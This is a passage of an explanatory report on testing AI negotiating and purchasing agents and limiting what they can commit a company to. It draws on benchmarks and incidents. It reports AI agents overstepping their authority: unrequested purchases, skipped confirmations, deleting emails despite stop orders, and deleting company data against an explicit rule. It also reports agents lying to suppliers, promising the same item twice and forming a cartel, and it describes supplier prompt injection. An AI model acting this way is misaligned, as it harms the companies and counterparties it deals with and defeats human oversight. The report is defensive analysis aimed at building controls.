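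GPT-4o-mini broke its budget least often in the earlier experiment by Zhu and colleagues, at a rate of 0.36%. The contrast probably arises because checking a budget means comparing a price with a limit, while checking a profit means estimating how many units will sell. An agent that reliably stays within its budget may therefore still be unfit to choose quantities, so the company should test the two abilities separately.

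### Who captures the gain

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the split of the gain between buyer and seller depended heavily on which company had made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. These figures are a poor guide to how a model will do against other models. As a buyer, Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, took 91% of the gain from a copy of itself but only 61% from Google's Gemini-3-Pro. This is partly because Qwen3-Max is a weak seller. It kept just 27% of the gain when selling to the other companies' flagships. A company should therefore test a buying agent against supplier agents that run on several different models.

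Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2.

The prompts also gave both agents a discount factor for each side, which measures patience as the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one more round. At 0.9, a deal loses 10% of its value each round, and at 0.4 it loses 60%. Buyers got 40% of the gain when they were the impatient side and 71% when the supplier was. The benchmark predicts about 13% and 91%, so the agents responded in the right direction but stayed much closer to an even split.

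Liang and Xu analyzed how patience, the model's tier, the level of demand and who made the first offer affected the division. Together these explained only about 15% of the variation between deals, and the rest came from other factors, including the maker of the model. Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single influence, responsible for 90% of the explained variation.

Patience is still useful because the company can set the number in the prompt to something other than its real cost of waiting. When the real factor was 0.9, supplier agents on each of the nine models did best on average with the true number. Buyer agents on four models also did best with the true number, but those on the other five earned more when the prompt understated the buyer's patience. Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings using the same negotiations in which they measured the benefit, which tends to exaggerate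 it. The supplier also knew the buyer's setting, which a real supplier would not. A company can try several values on one set of test purchases, but it should confirm the best one on another set.

Stronger models also won better prices when the goods were real. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace for a week. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody approved its deals. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

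Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market in which the agents made deals but nobody exchanged anything. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of its flagship at the time, Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

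A 12% disadvantage would more than cancel the invented company's 3% saving. But second-hand goods probably leave more room for haggling than conveyor rollers. Anthropic also sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the larger one is worth paying for.

The participants with the weaker agent didn't notice that they were doing worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Asking the plant engineer whether she is happy with the price of her rollers is therefore a poor test of the agent. The company would learn more by having two agents each negotiate the same purchase separately and comparing the results.

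One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had learned his tastes from an interview of less than ten minutes, which evidently did not cover all his possessions. A purchasing agent without access to the company's stock records could make the same mistake, and comparing prices would not reveal it. The test should therefore include some requests for goods that are already in the warehouse.

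### How instructions change the results

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on how much it sold or the prices it got. Instructions mattered more in a competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues organised for people who wrote their own negotiating agents (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. According to Liang and Xu, the full competition had 286 entrants and 182,812 negotiations. The agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).

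Agents instructed to be warm and friendly reached more deals but got less from each one than other agents did, while dominant agents got more. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entrant whose agent was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it captured little value overall. A company that scored only completed deals would see this agent's good prices but miss the purchases it failed to make.

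The overall winner worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every one of its nearly 400 negotiations. A company can easily copy this method, but it should still check the walk-away point with ordinary software, because the winner ran on GPT-4o-mini, the same model that accepted so many losses in Liang and Xu's game.

Results from one kind of negotiation can easily be misused to support claims about another. MIT IDE reports that the agents built to trade fresh produce drew on 182,812 simulations and reached agreement more than 90% of the time. The competition had exactly the same number of negotiations. If they are the same ones, the agreement rate comes from agents bargaining over chairs, rentals and jobs, and provides little evidence of how well agents trade produce.

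### What short tests miss

Liang and Xu kept their game simple so that they could compare the agents with a known best strategy. The agents knew the retail price, the supplier's cost and the possible levels of demand. A real buyer rarely knows the supplier's cost and has to estimate demand from its own records, which may be wrong. The game also had no delivery dates, warranties, defective goods or rival suppliers, and there was no penalty for failing to agree. Both sides were language models, although many real suppliers are people.

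The researchers also left out the guardrails that a company would normally have. With them, a real system might do better than its model did in the game, or it might do worse because of bad data. A company can use the loss-making rates to rule out weak models, but not to predict how often its own agent will fail.

Most short tests end when the two sides agree. A real company then has to pay for the goods, store them and cope if they arrive late, and each order affects what it should buy next. Researchers study these effects by having an agent run a simulated business for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a vending machine to manage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran it well in its best attempt. In its shortest attempt, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it assumed its orders had arrived when they had not. It then failed to restock the machine and sent emails announcing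 that the business was closing.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers on the internet and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, and even reliable ones can deliver late or go out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the order details, then found that the supplier had closed. It also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks, which was too much for goods it had to resell.

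Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with an average final balance of about $8,000, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the leading model's balance. The final balance also depends on how well the agent sells, so a company that wants to judge how well it buys should look at the individual orders as well as the score.

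It is useful to compare the agent with an ordinary program in such tests, because a company whose agent cannot outperform a reorder rule would do better to keep the rule. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models each manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. For comparison, they used a program that set stock targets from the last 30 days of sales and restocked the machines weekly. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three runs. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program.

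The runs also contained ordering mistakes that a test of single deals would miss. In one run, Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some had stopped selling. It bought 80 more units of one product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. Each order might have looked fine to someone who checked only the price. GLM-5.3-Flash asked for four deliveries that the warehouse could not fill, corrected the problem, and asked for the same four again five days later.

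Results could vary widely between runs of the same model. Kimi K3's final assets had a standard deviation of about 42,000 yuan around an average of 92,000, so a customer could have learned very little from a single good run. A good score on one measure could also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted only 0.16% of its stock, partly because it held so little that its machines were empty about a quarter of the time.

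Andon Labs has since tried newer models with real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents started small online businesses. One business lost $503 while making two sales. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. Few new businesses make a profit in three days, so this is weak evidence about what the agents could eventually do. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, even though it sold nothing. A purchasing test that only penalises bad deals would likewise give its best score to an agent that never buys anything.

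### How many trials are enough

The 3/*n* rule for real deals also applies to simulated trials. It follows because an agent with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure. At a failure rate of 1%, an agent would pass all 300 of 300 trials about 5% of the time. A clean run of 300 is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%, or 40 bad deals a year for the invented company.

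Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a few failures loosen the bound considerably:

| Trials | Failures | The true rate could still be about | Bad deals among 4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 40 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 10 |

The more a bad deal costs, the lower the rate of bad deals must be. On ordinary purchases, the invented company breaks even when 6% of deals are bad, so a few hundred trials are plenty. If a bad deal would cost $360,000, the break-even rate is 0.1%, and the company needs 3,000 trials without a bad deal just to show that it would not lose money on average.

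Ranking agents takes far fewer trials than detecting rare failures. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify the same winner at least 95% of the time. Every negotiation adds information about an agent's average score, but most add little about a failure that happens once in a thousand deals. A vendor may be right that its agent beat the competition over 200 negotiations, but that result does not show that loss-making deals are rare.

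The produce-trading system completes a deal in 22 seconds, according to MIT IDE, so running 3,000 trials in a row would take about 18 hours. Writing enough different test cases is more work. If the company repeats 30 cases 100 times each, it has 3,000 results, but they are not independent, because an agent that misreads a contract once will probably misread it again. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats per case and *ρ* measures how similar the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 repeats and a *ρ* of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 275 independent ones.

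The test cases also need to resemble the company's actual purchases. At the invented company, 6% of the 400 deals with new suppliers or doubtful data went bad, compared with about 0.4% of the other 3,600. If the company tested only familiar suppliers with clean records, it would measure a failure rate of about 0.4% and leave out the purchases that produce most of its bad deals. It could include more of the difficult cases to estimate their failure rate more precisely, as long as it reports the two rates separately or weights them by how common each kind of purchase is.

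Past purchases make good test cases because the company knows how they turned out. The company should also add cases with deliberate faults, such as a record that counts boxes as single items, a quote with an old date, or an order that duplicates existing stock. Someone has to write down the acceptable outcomes for each case before the test. Ordinary software can then calculate the profit or loss from the final terms, without relying on the agent's report of its own performance.

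Developers also tend to adjust an agent until it passes the cases in front of them. Vaccaro and colleagues guarded against this by letting entrants practise on the sale of a used lamp and then scoring them on negotiations they had not seen. The company can likewise hold back some of its cases. Once a developer has rewritten the agent's instructions to fix a failure on one of these cases, it is no longer unseen and the company needs to replace it.

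### Retesting after a change

A clean test result applies only to the model, instructions and kinds of counterparty tested. A newer, more capable model can still behave worse in some ways. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up. In one case it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. A company that upgrades its model to get better deals could end up with an agent that lies to suppliers.

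Small changes to the set-up can also shift the results. When Liang and Xu limited the agents to numerical offers without messages, the buyer's share of the gain rose from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini but fell for Google's two stronger models. Across all nine models, the agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. It may be reasonable for a company to restrict its agent to numerical offers for safety, but it should not assume that the agent will bargain as it did before.

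New counterparties can expose failures that earlier tests missed. The flagship models made no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations with copies of themselves. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, 3 of the 1,440 deals lost money for one side, all of them among the 480 in which Qwen3-Max was the supplier. The new pairings may not have caused these losses, because even at a rate of 3 in 480, Qwen3-Max would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of making no such deals in its 240 negotiations with itself.

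Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments. Liang and Xu's flagships included GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5. The agents in the latest trial with real businesses ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. Today's best models probably make fewer of the arithmetic mistakes that caused many losses for GPT-4o-mini, but a vendor handling thousands of small purchases may use an older or smaller model to save money. The customer should ask which model negotiates its deals and require notice before the vendor changes it.

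When the agent changes, the company can run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare them deal by deal. It should then run the new version on fresh cases. If the new version gets better prices on average but makes loss-making deals that the old one avoided, the company should keep the old version in use until it knows why.

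## Limiting what the agent can commit the company to

An agent that negotiates a good price can still commit the company to a purchase nobody authorised. For example, a plant engineer might ask what conveyor rollers cost, and the agent might respond by ordering $12,000 worth at a 10% discount. A test that scores only profit would not detect this mistake.

A single spending limit prevents very few of the ways an agent can exceed its authority. The agent can misread an instruction, lose one during a long session, or act on authority the company has since withdrawn. It can also promise the same thing twice, split an order to fit under a limit, or concede terms other than price.

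### Misread and lost instructions

In February 2025, Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs near his home. Within ten minutes, it had spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs and their delivery. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, Fowler had asked only for a price comparison, and Operator skipped the confirmation that OpenAI said it required before any purchase. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and promised better safeguards.

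No sensible spending limit would have blocked a $31 order. Withholding the ability to buy would have been safer, since comparing prices doesn't require a tool that places orders. Likewise, when the plant engineer asks about rollers, the agent should run in a session where it can only look up prices.

A larger mistake involved Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder who told an agent made by Tasklet to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, citing the New York Times. CommBox's *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here's What That Means*, a blog post by a software vendor, puts the figure at $31,000 and describes the deal as a sponsorship. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt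 contains conflicting instructions. "Get me a slot" and "keep costs down" conflict when the only available slot is expensive, and the agent has to favour one. Setting a maximum price and specifying what to do if nothing is available below it leaves less to interpretation.

An agent can also start with the right instruction and lose it. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue explained that her instruction was lost during compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of a long session with a shorter version so that the rest fits into the model's input. The size of her inbox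 had triggered the compaction.

Yue had used the same set-up successfully on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but thought she might have missed one. A purchasing agent could fail in the same way if "show me the final terms before you accept" appears at the start of a negotiation that runs to 80 emails. The company's tests should therefore include some negotiations long enough to trigger compaction. The harness can also add the instructions back after each compaction, but this works only if the model follows them.

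Yue sent the agent messages for several minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer. A company needs a way to stop its purchasing agent that doesn't depend on the agent reading a message. The simplest way is to disable the agent's account in the ordering system, so that any order it tries to place fails.

### Authority withdrawn during the talks

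Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000.

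Suppose the final price is $14,000:

| Day | Event | Limit the agent is using | Limit in the access system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up its limit | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2 | The manager corrects the limit | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | The agent accepts $14,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The ordering system can prevent this by checking the limit at the moment of commitment. When the agent submits the $14,000 deal on day 4, the system looks up the current limit and rejects the deal. The agent can then ask for fewer servers, or the manager can approve the higher price. The check has to run before the supplier receives the acceptance, because a later check can only report the problem. The system should also lock the limit while it runs the check and places the order, so that nobody can change the limit between the two steps.

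That check doesn't cover offers the agent has already sent. If the agent sent a $14,000 offer on day 1 and left it open for a week, the supplier could accept it on day 4 without the buyer's system doing anything. Lowering a limit should therefore also withdraw every open offer above the new limit. Making offers expire after 24 hours reduces the problem, but slower suppliers will miss some of them.

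The check takes a fraction of a second. Its main drawback is that when the access system is down, the safe response is to hold every order until it recovers. The invented company makes about 16 deals per working day, so a full day's outage would delay about 16 purchases.

Outsiders may also need to know that the company has withdrawn the agent's authority. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a customer who hands over payment credentials generally remains responsible for payments made with them until the bank learns that authority to use them has been withdrawn.

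### Promising the same thing twice

A company can make two promises that are each reasonable on their own but impossible to keep together. Its agent might negotiate with two roller suppliers for the same requisition and accept both offers, leaving the company with $24,000 worth of rollers when it needed $12,000 worth. Or it might promise each supplier all of next year's business in exchange for a discount.

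The best evidence on double promises comes from sellers' agents. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online marketplace for second-hand goods in which every buyer and seller was an agent. It ran three markets of 100 agents each for 30 simulated days, using a different model in each market and goods drawn from 20,367 real eBay items. It then ran copies of each market for another week, with one of five models controlling 20 of the agents. These agents had ordinary instructions, added deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders, which made 45 runs in total.

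The researchers counted six types of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller doesn't own
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a deal before inspection or delivery
- sharing personal details, or moving the conversation or payment off the platform
- making claims about reputation that the platform's records don't support

They also recorded how far each failure went, from the agent's written reasoning, to an attempt, to another agent's response, to the harmful outcome. This separates an agent that only considers selling a phone twice from one that does it.

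The platform did not set an item aside when a seller accepted an offer, so each seller had to keep track of its own promises. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. They made 71 such attempts, of which 58 reached the final stage. GPT-5.4-mini made 28, GPT-5.5 made 16, and the older GPT-5.4 made 7. The counts are too small to rank the models with confidence, but they give no reason to expect a newer model to solve the problem.

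Wang and colleagues then told the agents to complete at least three sales within five days and two purchases within three days, with a payment deadline and a price limit on each purchase. They did not tell the agents to break any rules.

| | Ordinary instructions | With targets and deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deals agreed | 1,457 | 1,921 |
| Attempts to promise an item twice | 71 | 107 |
| Double promises carried through | 58 | 95 |
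| Attempts per 100 deals | 4.9 | 5.6 |

Attempts rose for every model, but much of the increase probably came from the agents making more deals. If attempts had risen only in proportion to deals, there would have been about 94 instead of 107. This comparison is rough because the deals include purchases, and only a seller can promise an item twice.

The share of buyers' completed purchases that involved a seller's false description, a missing item or an item also promised to someone else rose from 14% to 19%. Of the 170 affected purchases under deadlines, 161 involved an item the seller had also promised to someone else.

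Ordering agents to exploit other traders mainly made them lie more about the goods. The share of sellers' deals that ended with an unavailable item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's rate of those two lies barely changed, but it kept promising items twice.

Trading second-hand phones and cameras is very different from industrial purchasing, and most companies' stock systems reserve goods once someone has sold them. The experiment is more useful for showing what happens when nothing outside the agent tracks its deals. A manager who tells a purchasing agent to close 20 deals by Friday applies the same kind of pressure. To prevent double buying, the ordering system can number each requisition and allow only one accepted offer against it. Promises about future business are easier to forbid altogether.

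### Eight negotiations and one budget

An agent can promise the same money to several suppliers, just as it can promise the same goods to several buyers. Suppose a company has $200,000 left in its maintenance budget and its agent is running eight negotiations at once, each for up to $50,000. Before each offer, the agent checks that the amount is within its limit and that the budget can cover it. All eight offers pass because the company hasn't spent any of the money yet. If all eight suppliers accept, the company will have committed up to $400,000.

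If each of the eight suppliers has a 40% chance of accepting, independently of the others, there is about a 17% chance that at least five accept and the company goes over budget. Suppliers' decisions are rarely independent, though. If market prices have just fallen, all eight may be eager to accept the agent's older, higher offer.

The company can prevent this by reserving money before each offer goes out. The rule is that money already committed, plus money reserved for open offers, plus the new offer must not exceed the budget. With $50,000 offers, it works like this:

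| Event | Committed | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Four offers go out | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| One supplier agrees to $42,000 | $42,000 | $150,000 | $8,000 |
| One supplier refuses | $42,000 | $100,000 | $58,000 |
| A fifth offer goes out | $42,000 | $150,000 | $8,000 |

The budget software has to handle the requests one at a time. If it looks up the balance for two offers before deducting either, it can reserve the same $50,000 for both. It should also keep the money reserved until the supplier can no longer accept the offer, even if the agent has crashed or moved on to another supplier.

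Reserving budget delays some offers. If suppliers take two days to answer, the last four negotiations may wait two days before the agent can make an offer, and some quotes will expire. The wait is much shorter if the company reserves the amount of each offer instead of the agent's full $50,000 limit. The same budget then covers 16 offers at the average purchase of $12,000. The agent can also ask all eight suppliers for quotes without reserving anything, since asking for a quote doesn't commit the company to anything.

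### Split orders and terms other than price

If the ordering system rejects a $90,000 order for exceeding a $50,000 limit, the agent may well try two $45,000 orders instead. This can happen without any intent to evade the limit, since smaller orders are an obvious way to finish the task. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* describes a consumer example in which an agent with a $3,000 holiday budget splits the trip across several charges without asking.

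The ordering system can catch split orders by adding up everything the agent has bought from one supplier in the past 30 days and comparing the total with the limit. This also delays legitimate purchases. If each order is $12,000, the fifth from the same supplier within 30 days brings the total to $60,000 and has to wait for a person to review it. Adding up only orders for the same item or requisition would cause fewer delays, but an agent could get around the rule by dividing an order among different item codes. When the system rejects an order for its size, it should also block further orders against that requisition until someone has reviewed it.

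The PYMNTS example includes another problem. The agent can choose a non-refundable fare and add travel insurance, because the traveller approved a budget without approving every choice inside it. In a company, the equivalent choices are the clauses of a contract. An agent that has instructions to lower the price, and no instructions about anything else, has every reason to trade the other terms away:

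- **Renewal.** The agent agrees to a $20,000 maintenance contract that runs for three years. A guardrail that checks only the annual price lets it through, although the company has committed $60,000.
- **Exclusivity.** A supplier takes 2% off a $12,000 order if the company buys all its rollers there for a year. The discount is worth $240. If the company spends $300,000 a year on rollers and could have saved 3% by having suppliers compete, it gives up $9,000.
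- **Liability.** The supplier caps its liability at the purchase price. If $12,000 worth of faulty rollers then causes $100,000 of damage, the company bears the other $88,000.

The ordering system should compare the agent's spending limit with the total cost of the contract, including any renewal the company can't cancel. It should also use the company's standard terms for everything except the price, quantity and delivery date, which the agent can fill in. Any other change sends the deal to a person for review. Suppliers that insist on their own terms will have to wait for that review, and some will drop the deal instead.

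Reid and colleagues note that two companies' software may attach different meanings to the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised". If "delivery by Friday" means arrival at the plant to the buyer and departure from the warehouse to the supplier, they have agreed to different things. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared vocabulary for such terms. One company can't impose that on a whole market, but it can define the terms in its standard contract.

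### Limits in the prompt and limits in the ordering system

A company can write a limit into the agent's prompt or build it into the ordering system as a guardrail. A limit in a prompt can disappear, as Yue's case shows, and an agent can also break a rule that is still in its instructions. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes an agent that deleted the data of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, in nine seconds while the founder was watching. When he asked why, the agent quoted the rule in its instructions against destructive commands and listed it among those it had violated. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but this reply suggests that the rule was available to it.

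*BazaarBench* supports the same conclusion. The ordinary prompt told sellers to list only what they owned, but GPT-5.4-mini tried 22 times to list something it didn't own. It made the same number of attempts when its instructions encouraged such listings.

A guardrail can also be too crude to help much. In the original 30-day markets, the platform compared the title of each listing with the seller's inventory and blocked mismatches. Agents made 318 attempts to list items they didn't own, and 292 of those listings still reached the market, so the check stopped at most 8%. A purchasing guardrail needs to compare item codes, quantities and totals, because searching a requisition for the word "rollers" would be about as weak.

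Guardrails also depend on people setting them up correctly. ICAEW recounts a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused a 13-hour disruption to a system for exploring costs on AWS, the company's cloud service. Amazon disputed the account and blamed a misconfigured role, meaning someone had set the wrong permissions. In the server example, the trouble also began when a manager typed $20,000 instead of $10,000.

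The most serious gap is that an agent can make a promise without using the ordering system. The Davos agent contacted people and negotiated with them, according to CommBox, so a cap on its payment card might have blocked the payment without preventing the promise. A purchasing agent with an email account could write "we accept" to a supplier even if the ordering system would have blocked the order. The supplier may then start cutting rollers before anyone has determined whether the email legally binds the company.

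The company can close this gap by restricting the agent's outgoing messages to forms with fields for price, quantity and date, but it will lose some deals. If agreements fell by 2.5 percentage points, as Liang and Xu saw with numerical offers, the invented company would lose about 100 deals a year and $36,000 in savings. A cheaper alternative is to let the agent write freely but state in every message, and in the supplier's contract, that only a numbered purchase order commits the company.

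Stating limits in the prompt still saves time, because an agent told that it can't accept exclusivity won't exchange 20 emails negotiating a deal that the ordering system will reject. The exception is the maximum price, which is better left out because agents given their full budget tended to reveal it or settle too soon.

### Controls and what they cost

**A schedule of authority** lists what the agent may do alone and what needs a person. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends that vendors put one in their contracts. It would cover the kinds of action the agent may take, the systems it may use, the conditions that trigger it and the points where a person must approve. The law firm is advising vendors, who want to avoid blame for whatever falls outside the list, but the customer can build its guardrails from the same document.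 The invented company's schedule might look like this:

| Action | Agent alone | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Request a quote | Approved suppliers | New suppliers |
| Make an offer | Up to the amount in the requisition, open for 24 hours | Larger or longer offers |
| Accept an offer | Total cost under $50,000, standard terms | Any changed clause |
| Cancel an order | While cancellation is free | Afterwards |
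| Promise future business | Never | Always |

The company should store the schedule where the ordering system can look it up for every transaction. A digitally signed version, called a mandate, is useful mainly for payments. Under the schedule, unusual deals have to wait for a human buyer, and some of their quotes expire in the meantime.

**Separate rights to offer and to accept** keep the agent from closing a deal by itself. The agent negotiates, but only the ordering system's account can issue a purchase order, after checking the terms. Accountants call this segregation of duties, and ICAEW's head of data analytics, Ian Pay, recommends it for AI agents. The agent should make its offers subject to the purchase order, since otherwise the supplier could close the deal by accepting. Some suppliers won't hold a price unless the offer is firm.

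**Final confirmation** checks that both sides have agreed to the same terms. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents produce a structured statement of the terms before either commits. Software can compare the two statements with each other and with the requisition in under a second, but it will miss a mistake that appears in all three. A person might catch that mistake, but the review costs $60 and delays the deal while it waits in the queue. The Legal Context Protocol, a system for recording the terms that agents accept, holds only high-value or unfamiliar purchases for a person to review, according to PYMNTS. Whether software or a person confirms the terms, the ordering system must be unable to proceed without that confirmation. Otherwise the agent can skip it, as Operator did when it placed the $31.43 order despite the promised confirmation.

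**A cooling-off period** gives the company time to cancel a deal after the agent has agreed to it. This helps with mistakes that people notice quickly, such as an order for ten times too many rollers, but not with a bad warranty clause that nobody reads until something breaks. Somebody also has to review the deals during that time. If both sides can cancel, suppliers will sometimes cancel because they found a better customer. A company can avoid this by holding its purchase order for an hour before sending it, which needs nobody's consent but risks losing the quote.

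**Duplicate-order checks** hold an order that resembles a recent one. They would have caught the repeat orders when the simulated vending business ordered the same 21 products six times. Duplicates also arise when a connection fails after the agent submits an order and the agent, getting no reply, submits it again. If each intended order has its own number, the ordering system can recognise and ignore the second copy. Looser checks, such as matching the same item and quantity within a week, will also delay some genuine repeat orders.

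Rough figures for the invented company show which of these controls are expensive. The number of deals each control affects is a guess, which a company should replace with a number from its own records. A lost deal costs the $360 the agent would have saved, assuming the company can still buy the goods at the ordinary price.

| Control | Assumed effect on 4,000 deals a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
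| Schedule of authority | 200 go to a buyer at $60 each, and 50 of those quotes expire | $30,000 |
| Separate right to accept | 40 suppliers refuse offers that aren't firm | $14,400 |
| Final confirmation by software | Seconds of delay | Close to zero |
| Final confirmation by a person | 4,000 reviews at $60 each, and 120 quotes expire | $283,200 |
| 24-hour cooling-off period | 80 suppliers cancel | $28,800 |
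| Duplicate-order check | 160 orders take a buyer ten minutes each | $2,100 |

The controls cost about $75,000 a year if a person doesn't confirm every deal, or 5% of the agent's $1.44 million in savings. They pay for themselves if they prevent seven worthless purchases of average size. Having a person confirm every deal would cost another 20% of the savings. If the agent saved only 0.9%, the reviewers' time alone would cost more than half of the savings.

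The figures don't include urgent purchases, for which a day's delay can cost far more than $360. If a stopped production line needs a part tonight, the company shouldn't impose a 24-hour cooling-off period on the order. A buyer on call can approve it by phone, which is safer than giving the agent an emergency exemption that it could apply to other orders.

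## Protecting the agent from deceptive and colluding counterparties

Limits in the ordering system cap how much a dishonest supplier can take, but the supplier can still influence every deal within those limits. To negotiate, an agent has to read quotes, catalogues and emails from the party that profits from misleading it. A language model receives that text in the same input as the company's instructions, with no reliable boundary between them. A supplier who finds a trick that works can also repeat it on every later purchase, since the agent may have no record of the previous one.

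Suppliers can mislead an agent in several ways, which call for different defences:

- **False facts.** The supplier claims that steel has risen 8%, or that another customer pays more.
- **Social pressure.** The supplier flatters the agent, invents a deadline or claims authority it doesn't have.
- **Extraction.** The supplier gets the agent to reveal its reserve price, the most the company would pay, and then asks for that amount.
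- **Prompt injection.** The supplier places text in a quotation, catalogue or invoice that the agent treats as an instruction, such as an order to ignore rival bids.

### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, looked for suppliers and set prices, and employees bargained with it over Slack. Most of the pressure came from customers, so the project is indirect evidence about purchasing, but it is still useful because employees spent months trying to talk the agent into bad deals.

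The first phase, in spring 2025, used Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic, employees persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted and give away goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also priced metal cubes without checking their cost and sold them at a loss. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount because about 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days. *AI Runs the Store*, from aicentral, reports that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over a month.

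In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic switched its agent, Claudius, to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius tools to see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. A person still checked every purchase. Anthropic also told Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request, and considers this one of its most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

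Anthropic made the changes over the same months, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts.

A second agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, set targets for Claudius and ruled on its requests. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the CEO. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

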